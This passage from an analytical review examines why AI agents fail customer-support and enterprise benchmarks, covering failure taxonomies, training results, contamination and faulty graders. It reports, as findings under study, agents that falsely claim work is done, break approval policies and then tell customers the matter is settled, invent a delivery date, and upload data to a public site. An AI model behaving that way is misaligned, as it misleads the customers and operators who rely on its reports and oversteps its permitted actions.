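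Surge AI's announcement describes a clearer case. An employee asked for the return status of a customer's computer, and the order was marked "delivered" without a date. In an email for the customer, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that the computer had arrived on November 5 and that the 21-day return window had closed. It had apparently taken the date from the shipment number, ship-251105-676. The computer had arrived on November 13, so on December 1, the date in the task, the customer still had three days to return it. GPT-5.2 found the right date by searching the shipments.

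This failure meets the first two conditions well. The policy has only one reading, the information was available, and another model found it. But one run can't show how often Gemini guesses a date instead of looking it up.

In the announcement's last example, an employee asked whether a customer qualified for the platinum loyalty tier. If she didn't, the agent had to calculate how much more she needed to spend and recommend products that cost more than that amount. GPT-5.2 correctly found that she had spent $12,083.17, far more than the $5,000 required. It then treated the remaining amount as $0 and made 11 more tool calls to find compatible products priced above $0. Opus 4.6 stopped after finding that she qualified.

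Faulty tasks are an unlikely explanation for the failures, since other runs got past most of these obstacles. The agents could take up to 1,000 steps, so they did not run out of time. Two models made overly specific searches, and GPT-5.2 had trouble with the ten-result limit on two tasks. Mehta and colleagues say that such patterns recur across models, but they give no counts. The examples therefore show that leading models made these mistakes, but not how many of the roughly 70% of runs that failed did so because of them.

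### Surge AI's hierarchy of abilities

A month earlier, Surge AI's researchers had proposed a more general account. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* covers 150 earlier Corecraft tasks, on which the best model passed about 61%. Expert evaluators read the failed runs and sorted the failures by type, and the researchers arranged the types in five levels:

| Level | What the agent must do | Example of a failure |
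|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Call the right tool with the right values | When searching for tickets from gold-tier customers, Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as the customer's ID |
| 2. Planning | Break the job into steps | To list the buyers of a recalled product, two models put its name in the field for its ID, instead of looking up the ID first |
| 3. Adaptability | Change an approach that isn't working | Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards |
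| 4. Groundedness | Keep to the facts of the situation | Kimi K2 Turbo knew the date was September 2025 but searched for orders from August 2024 |
| 5. Common sense | Understand what a message implies | GPT-5 didn't recognise a parent's refund request as a return |

In the "Vortex Labs" task, the database stores the name without the space, so a search for "Vortex Labs" returns nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched by product name instead. The three models that failed made the right calls in the right order but accepted the empty result as correct.

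In the refund task, GPT-5 had to find tickets filed under "other" that belonged under "returns". One came from a parent who wanted their money back after their son used their card without permission, and who noticed the purchase only when the package arrived. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but left it out of its answer. The researchers argue that, since the package had arrived, the request had to be a return, not a cancellation. A support worker might also see it as unauthorised card use, so the correct answer is a little less certain than in the "Vortex Labs" task.

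Another common-sense example depends on strange wording. A customer asks for the best graphics card under $900 and adds, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." Most people would guess that she was identifying herself, but GPT-5 took the sentence literally, as an instruction to change the name on the account.

According to the study, weaker models fail mostly at levels 1 and 2, while stronger ones have largely mastered these and fail mostly at levels 4 and 5. The researchers do not report how many failures fell into each level and leave that analysis to future work. They also say progress isn't strictly linear. The abilities overlap and can develop in parallel, and even leading models sometimes make basic mistakes with tools.

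Part of the pattern may come from the order of steps in a task. A model that puts "gold" in the wrong field never retrieves the tickets, so its understanding of what customers wrote in them is never tested. Weak models would therefore show few failures of common sense even if they had very little of it. To test the hierarchy, researchers could label the abilities each task requires before running any model, then check whether models master the lower levels first.

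The failures that Surge AI published a month later also fit the hierarchy poorly. GPT-5.2 gave up at the ten-result limit, and Opus 4.6 kept making overly specific searches. Both failed to change an approach that wasn't working, which is a failure of adaptability, the level 3 skill that the study describes as consistently present in stronger models. The benchmark's tasks had changed by then, so these cases don't show that the study was wrong about the earlier tasks. But they are a reason to keep checking every level, including those a model usually passes, instead of treating the levels as stages to complete in order.

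### Thinkingbox's categories

For Thinkingbox-bench, Li and colleagues did publish a distribution. They sorted the failed runs with fixed rules instead of having people read them. The rules look for evidence in the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the way the run ended. Each run gets only one label, the first in this order that applies:

| Order | Category | What the rule looks for | Average share of failures, 14 models |
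|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool usage | A tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover | 79.9% |
| 2 | No state-changing action | A required change that the agent never attempted | 2.9% |
| 3 | Incomplete user resolution | An incomplete or premature end to the conversation | 7.0% |
| 4 | Wrong state update | A change that went through but left the wrong records | 10.3% |

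The order in which the rules check for mistakes inflates the first category. Suppose an agent handling Marta's return gets an error from a shipping tool, carries on without the information, and then returns the lamp instead of the kettle. The rules would probably label this run "tool usage", even though the mistake that matters to Marta is the wrong item. If the rules checked for wrong state updates first, they would label the same run as one of those.

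The last category, at 10.3%, is correspondingly too small because it covers only the runs that hadn't already received another label. When Li and colleagues separately checked 79,853 failed runs, the final database differed from the golden state in 98.95% of them.

One of their examples shows the effect. In the late stand mixer case, described earlier, the agent made a wrong update by marking the customer's ticket "solved" when it should have been on hold. It also ended the conversation with a sentence fragment, "In the meantime?" Under the rules, the check for an incomplete ending comes first, so the run counts as an incomplete resolution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels record visible signs of failure, which may not be the cause.

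The strongest models have some of the largest shares of failures from tool usage. Tool usage accounts for 97.0% of failures for GPT-6 Astra and 96.4% for Claude Opus 5, but only 67.4% for o3-pro, a much weaker model on this test. Opus 5 still has fewer tool-usage failures than o3-pro because it fails much less often overall. These failures occur in about 32% of Opus 5's runs and 54% of o3-pro's, while wrong state updates occur in less than 1% and about 22%, respectively. The gap is proportionally much larger for wrong updates, so tool usage accounts for more of the failures Opus 5 still has.

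The mistakes also vary with the kind of work. Wrong state updates made up 29.9% of failures in car insurance, compared with 3.5% in travel. Insurance policies often set limits, and a tool may let the agent exceed them without returning an error, as with the third payment arrangement described earlier.

Li and colleagues print one full run for each category, and all four agents broke the company's policy:

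- The tool-usage example is the bank task in which the agent ignored an error. It had already read the rule about changes of access.
- In the example with no state-changing action, a customer asked about her ticket for a fitness tracker that the carrier had marked as delivered but that never arrived. The agent looked up the ticket and told her its status correctly. The policy also required it to put the ticket on hold during the carrier's investigation, and it didn't.
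- In the incomplete-resolution example, the agent closed the ticket for the stand mixer while the carrier still had the package.
- In the wrong-update example, the agent granted the third payment arrangement.

Two of these agents made almost the same mistake on different tasks, which is some evidence that the mistake recurs. But the four examples were chosen to illustrate the categories, so they can't show how common policy failures are. The test is also strict. In the fitness-tracker case, the agent failed even though the customer got a correct answer and replied that it solved her problem.

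### Missed steps in EnterpriseOps-Gym

Malay and colleagues also read failed runs by hand, focusing on those where the agent had made partial progress, and describe four recurring mistakes. Agents create a record without first looking up the records it depends on, omit follow-up steps that the policy requires after a change, use identifiers they haven't verified, and say the work is finished when it isn't.

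In a task about a VPN failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't verify that an incident number pointed to the right record. An employee had fixed the failure and wanted a draft help article linked to incident INC0000004, but two companies in the database each had an incident with that number. The agent's search returned the wrong company's incident, and the agent linked the article to it even though that incident was still open, described a different problem and belonged to a different employee. The agent also published the article, because the tool did so by default, although both the request and the policy called for a draft.

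In another task, a Claude Sonnet model had to link an article to a customer's case and assign the case to an employee in a new support group. It found the right article, saw that it was retired, and republished it. It then created the group, added the employee and assigned the case to her. But the policy requires a case to be marked "pending" once it has an article attached, and the agent left this one marked "new". It passed four of the five checks and failed the task.

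A third example raises more doubt about the task. An administrator asked the agent to "wrap up" an employee's case and add a survey. The agent created the survey but didn't close the case or deactivate its remaining tasks, both of which the policy required. The expected solution also records the case as approved. The administrator had the power to approve it, but Malay and colleagues' summary of the request mentions only that the problem was resolved. An employee might reasonably have wanted to check, but the agent had instructions not to ask for confirmation.

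To see which requirements agents missed most often, Malay and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the database checks into three types. Some test whether the agent achieved the main goal, some whether the records are still consistent with one another, and some whether the agent followed the rules on permissions and procedure. The pass rates for five of the eight areas of work were:

| Area | Main goal | Consistent records | Policy |
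|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 58.3% | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| IT support | 53.7% | 50.6% | 30.0% |
| Human resources | 63.2% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Email | 70.9% | 76.5% | 79.2% |
| Calendar | 71.5% | 62.5% | 76.1% |

Malay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle most with policy. This is true in customer service, IT support and human resources, which have the most policy checks. But in email and calendar work, agents did better on policy than on the main goal, although those results come from only 12 and 19 samples.

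Agents also had trouble recognising when they should do nothing. GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting had the best result on the 30 impossible tasks, at 53.9%. The same configuration passed only 21.9% of tasks on average across the benchmark, so a willingness to decline doesn't imply skill at other tasks.

### What human-written plans changed

An agent that misses a step may not have known that the step was necessary, or it may have known and failed to carry it out. Malay and colleagues tried to separate these by giving agents a plan along with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked with no plan, with a plan it had written itself, and with the plan written by the human expert:

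| Area | No plan | Own plan | Human-written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 16.7% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| IT support | 17.6% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Human resources | 21.6% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The human plans helped a small model even more. Qwen3-4B passed 3.8% of customer-service tasks alone and 37.2% with the plans, slightly more than the 34.2% that Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, passed without a plan.

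Finding the right tool appears to have been a much smaller obstacle. When Malay and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 15 extra tools that looked relevant but weren't needed, its average pass rate rose slightly, by 0.07 to 2.35 percentage points. An agent that had to choose from all 512 tools might still have more trouble.

The experiment shows that agents can carry out much more of the work with human plans than they manage alone. Malay and colleagues take this as evidence that planning is the main bottleneck, but the improvement may come as much from having a person interpret the rules as from better planning. The human plans list the steps and give reasons for each one, based on the policy, the request and the available tools. A plan for the help-article task could therefore include the instruction to mark the case "pending", which the agent forgot to do.

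Many runs failed even with the human plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 44% of the time in customer service and human resources, and two-thirds of the time in IT support. The agents may have strayed from the plans or filled in wrong values, and some of the tasks or checks may be faulty.

Dividing the work among several agents didn't help much either. When a separate agent carried out each part of a plan, the pass rate rose from 17.6% to 20.0% in IT support, but it fell slightly in customer service and dropped from 21.6% to 18.5% in human resources. Malay and colleagues suggest that the steps depend too much on one another to be split up.

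### Where the analyses agree and clash

The three teams seem to disagree about tools. Surge AI's researchers think strong models have largely mastered them, and Malay and colleagues say that they are not the main problem, but Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to tool usage. Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. The table applies each team's definitions to the same three mistakes:

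| Mistake | Corecraft hierarchy | Thinkingbox-bench | EnterpriseOps-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the empty search for "Vortex Labs" | Adaptability | Tool usage | No close match |
| Granting a third payment arrangement | No close match | Wrong state update | Policy violation |
| Linking an article to the wrong company's incident | Adaptability or groundedness | Wrong state update | Unverified identifier |

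Surge AI's researchers count only badly made calls as tool-use failures. Li and colleagues also count correct calls that return an error or find nothing, if the agent doesn't recover. Their 80% figure is therefore consistent with the view that strong models usually make valid calls.

Similarly, Surge AI's researchers consider planning largely mastered, while Malay and colleagues consider it the main bottleneck. Different models don't explain this disagreement, because both teams tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In the Corecraft study, a typical planning failure is searching for a product's orders without first looking up its ID. Malay and colleagues also expect a plan to include everything the policy requires along the way, which is much harder.

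Agents can also fail in different ways on each test. Most of the published Corecraft failures involve finding information, while those from the other two tests involve changing records under long policies. The Corecraft hierarchy has no level for following written rules, but agents break such rules in all four of Li and colleagues' examples and in the weakest results from EnterpriseOps-Gym's service departments.

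All three teams found agents that carried on after a result that should have made them reconsider, such as an empty search result, a list of exactly ten orders, an error message, or an incident with the wrong description. The agents often then gave a confident answer or reported success. This is the best-supported weakness in the three analyses because it appears in different tests and models, and in several cases another agent handled the same situation correctly.

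How often this happens is still uncertain. Thinkingbox-bench runs each task 20 times, so researchers could use it to help measure this by counting how often a model repeats the same mistake on tasks that other models pass. An agent that ignores an error in all 20 runs of such a task very probably has a gap, while one that does so once may only be unreliable.

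## Whether low scores rise with more reasoning, training and newer models

Even if an agent makes the same mistake in all 20 runs, this is evidence about only one model, at one setting, at the time of the test. A company could let the model reason for longer, train it on similar work, or replace it with a newer one. If such a routine change removes most of the failures, the old score may have been accurate at the time, but it did not show a lasting limit.

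### More reasoning

Many current models write out private working before they send a message or call a tool. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write. Mehta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Corecraft in three configurations:

| Configuration | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No effort setting listed | 22.10% |
| High effort | 26.20% |
| Maximum effort with adaptive thinking | 30.80% |

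With adaptive thinking, the model reasons more on harder steps. All three rows use the same underlying model, Opus 4.6, so it already had the abilities needed to pass the additional tasks. The lowest score therefore understates what it could do.

Opus passed 39% more tasks in the last configuration than in the first, but the extra reasoning reduced its failures by only about a ninth. Mehta and colleagues give no error ranges for these scores. On a test of 150 tasks (the size of an earlier Corecraft test set), a difference of four points could easily be chance, though the rise of 8.7 points over two steps is more convincing.

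Effort also affects rankings. Opus 4.6 led the table in its last configuration, but in its first it ranked behind DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking, which passed 24.10% of tasks. A claim such as "the best model passes 30%" therefore applies to a model with particular settings.

Reasoning for longer is different from taking more turns. In Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), which announced an independent version of the ServiceNow test, the top scorer, Claude Fable 5, averaged only 6.5 turns per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a point lower and averaged 13.5 turns, while Grok 4.5 averaged 17.4, partly because it sometimes called the same tools repeatedly. These are different models, so the comparison can't show how more turns would affect any one of them, but it makes it unlikely that agents fail mainly because they stop too early. More reasoning may do harm on at least one kind of task,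 since GPT-5.2 had the best record of declining EnterpriseOps-Gym's impossible tasks at a low reasoning setting.

### Training on Corecraft

Mehta and colleagues also used Corecraft to train GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. They randomly split the tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing, and trained the model for one pass through the training tasks.

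As described earlier, the model made 16 attempts at each training task, and the reward for an attempt was the share of rubric criteria it met. In its usual form, the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives attempt i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the 16 attempts, and s is their standard deviation. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2, an attempt that met 80% of the criteria has an advantage of 1.5, and one that met 30% has an advantage of −1. Training makes the choices in the first attempt more likely and those in the second less likely. A technique called clipping limits how far a single update can shift the model. One epoch came to about 16,000 attempts.

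After training, the model passed 36.76% of the test tasks, up from 25.37%. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 33.49% and GPT-5.1 at high effort passed 36.86%. The 11.39-point gain after training is larger than the 7.05-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 150 test tasks, the standard error of the gain could be as much as five points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

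Mehta and colleagues compared runs of the same tasks before and after training. In one task, the agent had to find orders placed within 30 days after a customer opened a support ticket. The original model compared the dates inconsistently, while the trained one applied the window correctly. In another, about an incompatible computer build, the trained model identified that the case didn't fit the motherboard, recommended a new case and calculated the correct total. Both are improvements in the work itself. In a third example, the trained model wrote a better-organised email about a shipment, with the carrier, delivery window, next steps and contact details. That may be better service, but it may also reflect the preferences of the people who wrote Corecraft's rubrics.

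### Training on Thinkingbox

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, in the Thinkingbox software. Because their reward was the strict verdict, they needed tasks that the model sometimes passed, so they first ran it several times on each candidate task to estimate its chance of passing. If it passed k of n attempts, they described that chance ρ by the distribution

ρ ~ Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½)

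This gives a range of plausible pass rates instead of a single number. The researchers kept tasks for which most of that range lay between 8% and 90%. This rule would exclude a task as too hard if the model failed all eight attempts, and as too easy if it passed all eight. The final pool had 187 tasks, none of them from Thinkingbox-bench.

After 50 training steps, the model had improved in all five domains:

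| Domain | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.03% | 67.91% | 3.88 |
| Travel | 53.41% | 62.69% | 9.28 |
| Car insurance | 47.85% | 56.45% | 8.60 |
| Bank | 47.88% | 62.40% | 14.52 |
| Consulting | 45.69% | 54.51% | 8.82 |
| All tasks | 51.70% | 60.78% | 9.08 |

In one of the travel tasks, for example, a traveller wants to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and the policy requires a manager's approval first. Kundu and Milletarì (2026) report in *ThinkingBox* that the original model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 runs, issued a refund and told the traveller that everything was done. The trained model left the booking and its payments unchanged in all 20 runs.

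The examples in the previous section show this kind of failure, where an agent can read a rule but breaks it anyway. On this task, at least, the failure was not inherent to a model this size.

The trained Qwen model scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which passed 58.31% of runs. Li and colleagues emphasise this lead, but it is within the margin of error. Astra was also much more reliable, which single-run scores don't show. It passed 231 tasks in all 20 runs, compared with 107 for Qwen, up from 38 before training. A company that needs the same request handled correctly every time would still have reason to prefer Astra.

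Before training, Qwen had already passed 453 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 runs, so much of the gain could come from making occasional successes more frequent. Results for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, are consistent with this. Training raised its score in retail from 19.90% to 41.89%, but in consulting, where it had almost never succeeded, its score rose only from 2.33% to 3.37%. When the reward is all-or-nothing, a model that rarely succeeds gets few rewards to learn from.

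### A skill or a familiar format?

A model that scores higher after training may have become better at support work in general or only at tasks set in Corecraft's invented company, because the training and test tasks share the same records, tools and policies. For example, a model could learn that order searches return at most ten results, or that the shop writes "VortexLabs" without a space. It would then pass more test tasks without being any better at support work elsewhere. It could also learn how the rubrics word their requirements and which answers the judge accepts.

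Learning such quirks is still useful to a company that trains an agent on its own systems. If familiarity explains much of the gain, the original score was low partly because the agent lacked experience with Corecraft's shop.

A transfer test, in which the model works in an environment it did not train on, can help separate the two explanations. Mehta and colleagues ran GLM 4.6 on several outside tests before and after the Corecraft training:

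| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, single calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Berkeley leaderboard, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Knowledge of Corecraft's records can't explain these gains, because the other tests use their own records. Learning to please Corecraft's judge can't explain the last two gains either, because τ²-bench retail checks a database and Toolathlon checks the results of the agent's actions. Unless the gains are chance, the agent must have improved at something more general. τ²-bench retail and Toolathlon each have only a little over a hundred tasks, so luck could explain much of either gain, but it is reassuring that all four scores rose.

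τ²-bench retail is a near relative of Corecraft, since both involve an online shop with orders, returns and a support policy. Toolathlon is further away. Its 108 tasks use 32 applications and 604 tools, and include grading coursework and managing computer clusters. The team ran each task three times. The number of tasks that the model passed at least once rose from 32 to 38, while the number it passed all three times rose from 10 to 19. Here too, training did more for reliability than for the range of tasks the model could do at all.

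It is less clear exactly what carried over. The trained model took 33.2 turns per Toolathlon task, compared with 27.9 before, and Mehta and colleagues suggest that it explored more and checked its work. Such a general habit of persistence would help with many of the search failures on Corecraft, but it is narrower than learning to reason about policies. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the gains on the others don't show how much of the 11-point gain on Corecraft reflects general skill.

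Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of their environment, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation, as they acknowledge in their plans for future work. They trained only one base model and did not compare Corecraft with a degraded version with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or fewer records. A much cruder environment might have produced the same gains. They cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning on tool use carried over to unfamiliar tools. Surge AI employs the researchers and sells training data, so an independent comparison would be especially valuable.

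The tasks in Li and colleagues' Thinkingbox-bench are new to the trained Qwen model, but the software, the style of the tools and the strict checks are the same as in training. GPT-5 Chat played the customer in training and GPT-5.4-mini plays it in the benchmark, which makes familiarity slightly less of a concern, because the model can't simply have learned the habits of one simulated customer. But scores on this benchmark alone can't show how well the model would do at a company with different software.

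### Newer models

Thinkingbox-bench gives the cleanest comparison across model generations because it tests them on the same tasks with the same surrounding software. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader on Corecraft, passed 32.09% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5, passed 66.50%. On car insurance tasks, the pass rate rose from 8.30% to 65.80%.

That jump may not mean that a capability gap closed, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model of the same generation as Opus 4.6, passed 54.40% of the insurance runs. Opus 4.6's score of 8.30% may reflect something particular to how it worked with the tools or instructions, rather than what models of early 2026 could do.

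Other tests have a longer history. The table combines the first published scores with later ones from Sierra and Artificial Analysis:

| Test | First result | Mid-2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 49%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (June 2025) | – | 99.1%, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 |
| τ-knowledge banking | 25.5%, GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 37.4%, GPT-5.5 (May) | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 37.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 (March 2026) | 51%, Claude Fable 5 (July) | 51.1%, Claude Fable 5 |

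Agents used to fail half the tasks in the telecom domain and now fail almost none. In 2025, guiding a customer through fixing a phone looked like a serious weakness, but on these tasks it no longer is. The top three models in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* include GLM-4.7-Flash, at 98.8%, but none of the models that lead most general rankings. With scores this high, the test can't distinguish the strongest models from much lighter ones.

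The banking tasks come from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. The agent serves customers of a fictional financial company and has to find the rules in a collection of 698 documents. A task draws on about 19 of them and needs between nine and ten tool calls on average. Some procedures, and the tools they require, appear only in the documents. GPT-5.5 passed 20.6% of the tasks in all four runs, compared with 9.3% for the best model in March.

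Sierra's analysis of the runs suggests that newer models search better. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, less than half of GPT-5.2's 19.4, but it used more precise queries and searched again when the customer raised something new. At launch, the best score was only about 40% even when the agent was given the right documents, so most of the failures must have come from mistakes in applying the rules. The scores of over 50% in December suggest that agents have also improved at applying them.

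Better models don't explain all of this rise, however. Between March and May, Sierra moved to a standard set of search tools, and GPT-5.5 ran at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2 had. Later, Pinecone, a company that sells search software for agents, quoted a leaderboard score of 46.4% for GPT-5.5, nine points above the same model's score in May. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted new versions of the tasks and a grader that no longer mishandled certain runs in which the agent recovered from a setback. The company reported that most models' overall scores on its index of many tests moved by less than a point. But the banking test made up only 14% of the version of the index introduced in June, so a one-point change in the index could correspond to a change of as much as seven points in the test.

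The best score on EnterpriseOps-Gym first jumped from 37.4% to 51%, but it has hardly moved since July. The jump is partly due to a change of software, because Artificial Analysis runs its version, with 1,117 tasks, in its own harness. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3.7 Flash second, with 50.4%. It has also run the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at low and medium effort, but that model is not in the top three. It might do better at a higher setting. The pause may also mean that the remaining tasks are much harder, or that some of them are faulty. The July leader passed 79% of the individual checks. Human resources and IT support, which have long policies, were the hardest areas.

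Corecraft's 30.80% score dates from February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was new. Given how much scores on the other tests have changed, it is weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of the year.

### When similar environments become training data

Mehta and colleagues write that Surge AI developed Corecraft for both training and evaluating leading models. Developers can therefore use a model's failures to decide what to train for next, and the model's next score may partly reflect training in Corecraft itself.

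The effect of training depends on how similar it is to the test. At one extreme, the agent sees the test itself. One agent's results were withdrawn from the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Such a score doesn't measure ability, since the agent could have copied the answers.

The Corecraft and Thinkingbox experiments trained agents on other tasks from the same environment used to test them. The resulting scores predict how well a trained agent would handle new requests at that company, but they are a poor basis for comparison with models that were not trained in that environment. This is another reason for caution about Qwen's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

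The hardest case to detect is training on a different company that resembles the one in the test. GLM 4.6 gained 7.4 points on τ²-bench retail this way, without training on the benchmark itself. If developers have trained their models in many such environments, some of the progress on the tau-bench family may have come from that training. The telecom tasks would be especially easy to imitate because a program generates them from a list of faults. This would not require cheating. The models may really have become better at this kind of support work, while their scores have become less predictive of how they would handle kinds they weren't trained for.

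Artificial Analysis has changed its index partly in response to such problems. In June 2026, it replaced the telecom test with the banking one, which separated the leading models better (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, it replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 tasks are private, and said the update as a whole aimed to prevent gaming and reduce saturation. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both tau-bench tests as legacy evaluations, while EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, which is partly private, remains a current additional evaluation.

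Scores on the replacement were also low at first. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit but completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of tasks.

Keeping tasks private prevents a developer from training on them directly, but not from training on similar ones. A stronger check would hold back a whole company, with its tools, records and policies, instead of a random sample of tasks. With Thinkingbox's five domains, researchers could train a model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this with each domain held back in turn. If training on the other four domains stopped a model from granting third payment arrangements at the insurance company, the model would have learned something about following rules that applies to companies outside its training.

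## Failures caused by the test and not the agent

Training the agent can't fix a failure that the test caused. A task may have no single right answer, or its grader may reject good work. The simulated customer may invent a fact, or the software that runs the model may cut it off before it finishes. Some of these faults also let bad work pass.

### Two results for the same company

Surge AI's own figures show how much a score can depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* gave GPT-5.2 a pass rate of 61% on 150 Corecraft tasks, ahead of GPT-5 at 57%. In February, Mehta and colleagues published results for another set of 150 tasks at the same simulated company. Both models did far worse, and GPT-5 came out ahead:

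| | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 24.77% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 30.45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 24.84% |
| Tasks | 150 | 150, held out at random from 1,150 |
| To pass, a run needs | The correct answer or action, judged with rubrics | Every rubric criterion |
| GPT-5.2's reasoning effort | High | Not stated |

The tasks, the grading or the settings must have changed between January and February, because GPT-5.2 did not become 36 points worse in a month. The February tasks were probably harder, but the researchers don't say whether the two sets overlap or whether they removed easy tasks in between. The rule for passing may also have become stricter. The January description doesn't require a run to meet every criterion, so a run with a minor omission might have passed then and failed a month later. The researchers also don't report the number of runs. The February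 score is presumably an average over several, since 24.77% of 150 tasks is 37.2 tasks.

The researchers don't explain the reversed order either. Chance could explain it, because GPT-5.2's lead in January and GPT-5's lead in February are each only about one standard error. But GPT-5.2 also lost a 21-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which is harder to explain by chance. A lower reasoning setting would explain both changes. The February table labels another model "GPT-5.1 High" but lists GPT-5.2 without a setting. On the larger Corecraft set that Mehta and colleagues used for their main comparison, GPT-5.2 ran at high effort and again had a large lead over Gemini 3 Pro, passing 29.70% compared with 14.40%.

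Selecting tasks for difficulty can lower a score without any change in the agent. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test led by Google DeepMind in which agents work across 35 simulated services, including email, payments and support tickets. Its writers kept a task only if a leading model, chosen at random from three, had failed it.

Suppose a model passes half of the draft tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its average is 60%. The testers run it once on each draft and keep the tasks it fails. They keep 10% of the easier tasks and 70% of the harder ones, so only one in eight of the remaining tasks is an easier one. If ρ is the model's chance of passing a task, its expected score on the tasks they keep is

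average of ρ(1 − ρ) / average of (1 − ρ)

The model's score is now 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%, down from 60%, even though the model hasn't changed. Its failures on the remaining tasks are real, but they don't show how often it would fail across all the drafts.

### Graders that reject correct work

In one MultiVerse task, the agent has to send an email that mentions a time. The original check looked for "7:30" and did not accept "19:30", so an agent that used the 24-hour clock would have failed. Yang and colleagues corrected the check to accept both forms. It also accepts 7:30 in the morning, so they rely on another grader to catch that mistake. A different check found the words "deploy tonight" in a message that postponed a software release and rejected the message.

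MultiVerse makes such errors easier to find by grading the final records with both ordinary code and an LLM judge, which compares the agent's changes with those of a reference solution and allows valid alternatives. In an early round of 19,850 runs, the code rejected 561 runs that the judge accepted, and the judge rejected 998 that the code accepted. A language model reviewed a sample of these disagreements, and its verdicts suggested that the code had wrongly rejected about 415 runs and the judge about 523.

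Together, those are 4.7% of all runs. A run has to pass both graders, so each of these errors could turn a success into a failure, although some of the runs would have failed another check anyway. The true number may be higher, because this method misses correct runs that both graders rejected.

Judges also pass some runs that should fail. After the team had repaired the code, human reviewers checked the judges' verdicts on 200 runs and changed the outcome of eight. Six had wrongly passed and two had wrongly failed, so the judges' mistakes raised the success rate from 42% to 44%. The reviewers saw each verdict and its explanation before deciding, which may have made them too ready to agree.

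In one false pass, an agent that needed to share an image uploaded it to a public image-hosting website. The graders passed the run because they checked the simulated services and found the task complete. This false pass would worry a company more than a wrong date format. Yang and colleagues then tightened the restrictions on what agents could reach.

### Tasks without a single right answer

An agent can fail a task because the reference answer is arbitrary, even when the grader works correctly. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of tau-bench's airline and retail tasks were invalid, either because no agent could solve them or because the reference answer depended on an arbitrary choice. In some tasks, the customer has several payment cards, but the simulated user's instructions don't specify which one to use. The agent has to pick one, and it passes only if its choice matches the reference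 answer.

Faulty tasks account for a larger share of a strong agent's failures than of a weak agent's. With the scoring corrected, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19 of its 150 runs on the English airline tasks. Thirteen of those failures were on six faulty tasks that Yano and colleagues later repaired. The small model Qwen3.5-4B failed 107 runs, of which only 15 were on the same six tasks.

After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on the six airline tasks rose from 27.8% to 77.8%. The repaired versions are in Japanese, so the comparison isn't exact. But the model scored about ten points lower in Japanese on the airline tasks that needed no repair, so the change of language doesn't explain the improvement. On 12 repaired retail tasks, GLM-5.2's pass rate rose from 44.4% to 77.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 58.3% to 61.1%.

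A simple formula shows how much faulty tasks can explain. If a share f of the tasks is impossible and the agent's overall pass rate is S, its pass rate on the sound tasks is

S / (1 − f)

If 10% of tasks are impossible, excluding them raises a score of 87.3% to 97.0%, which leaves few real failures. The same correction raises the best score in the main Corecraft comparison by Mehta and colleagues from 30.8% to only 34.2%. Impossible tasks alone could explain that score only if they made up more than two-thirds of the tasks in the comparison, several times the share Yano and colleagues found in tau-bench. Mehta and colleagues report no audit of the tasks, so the real share is unknown.

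### Simulated customers who get the facts wrong

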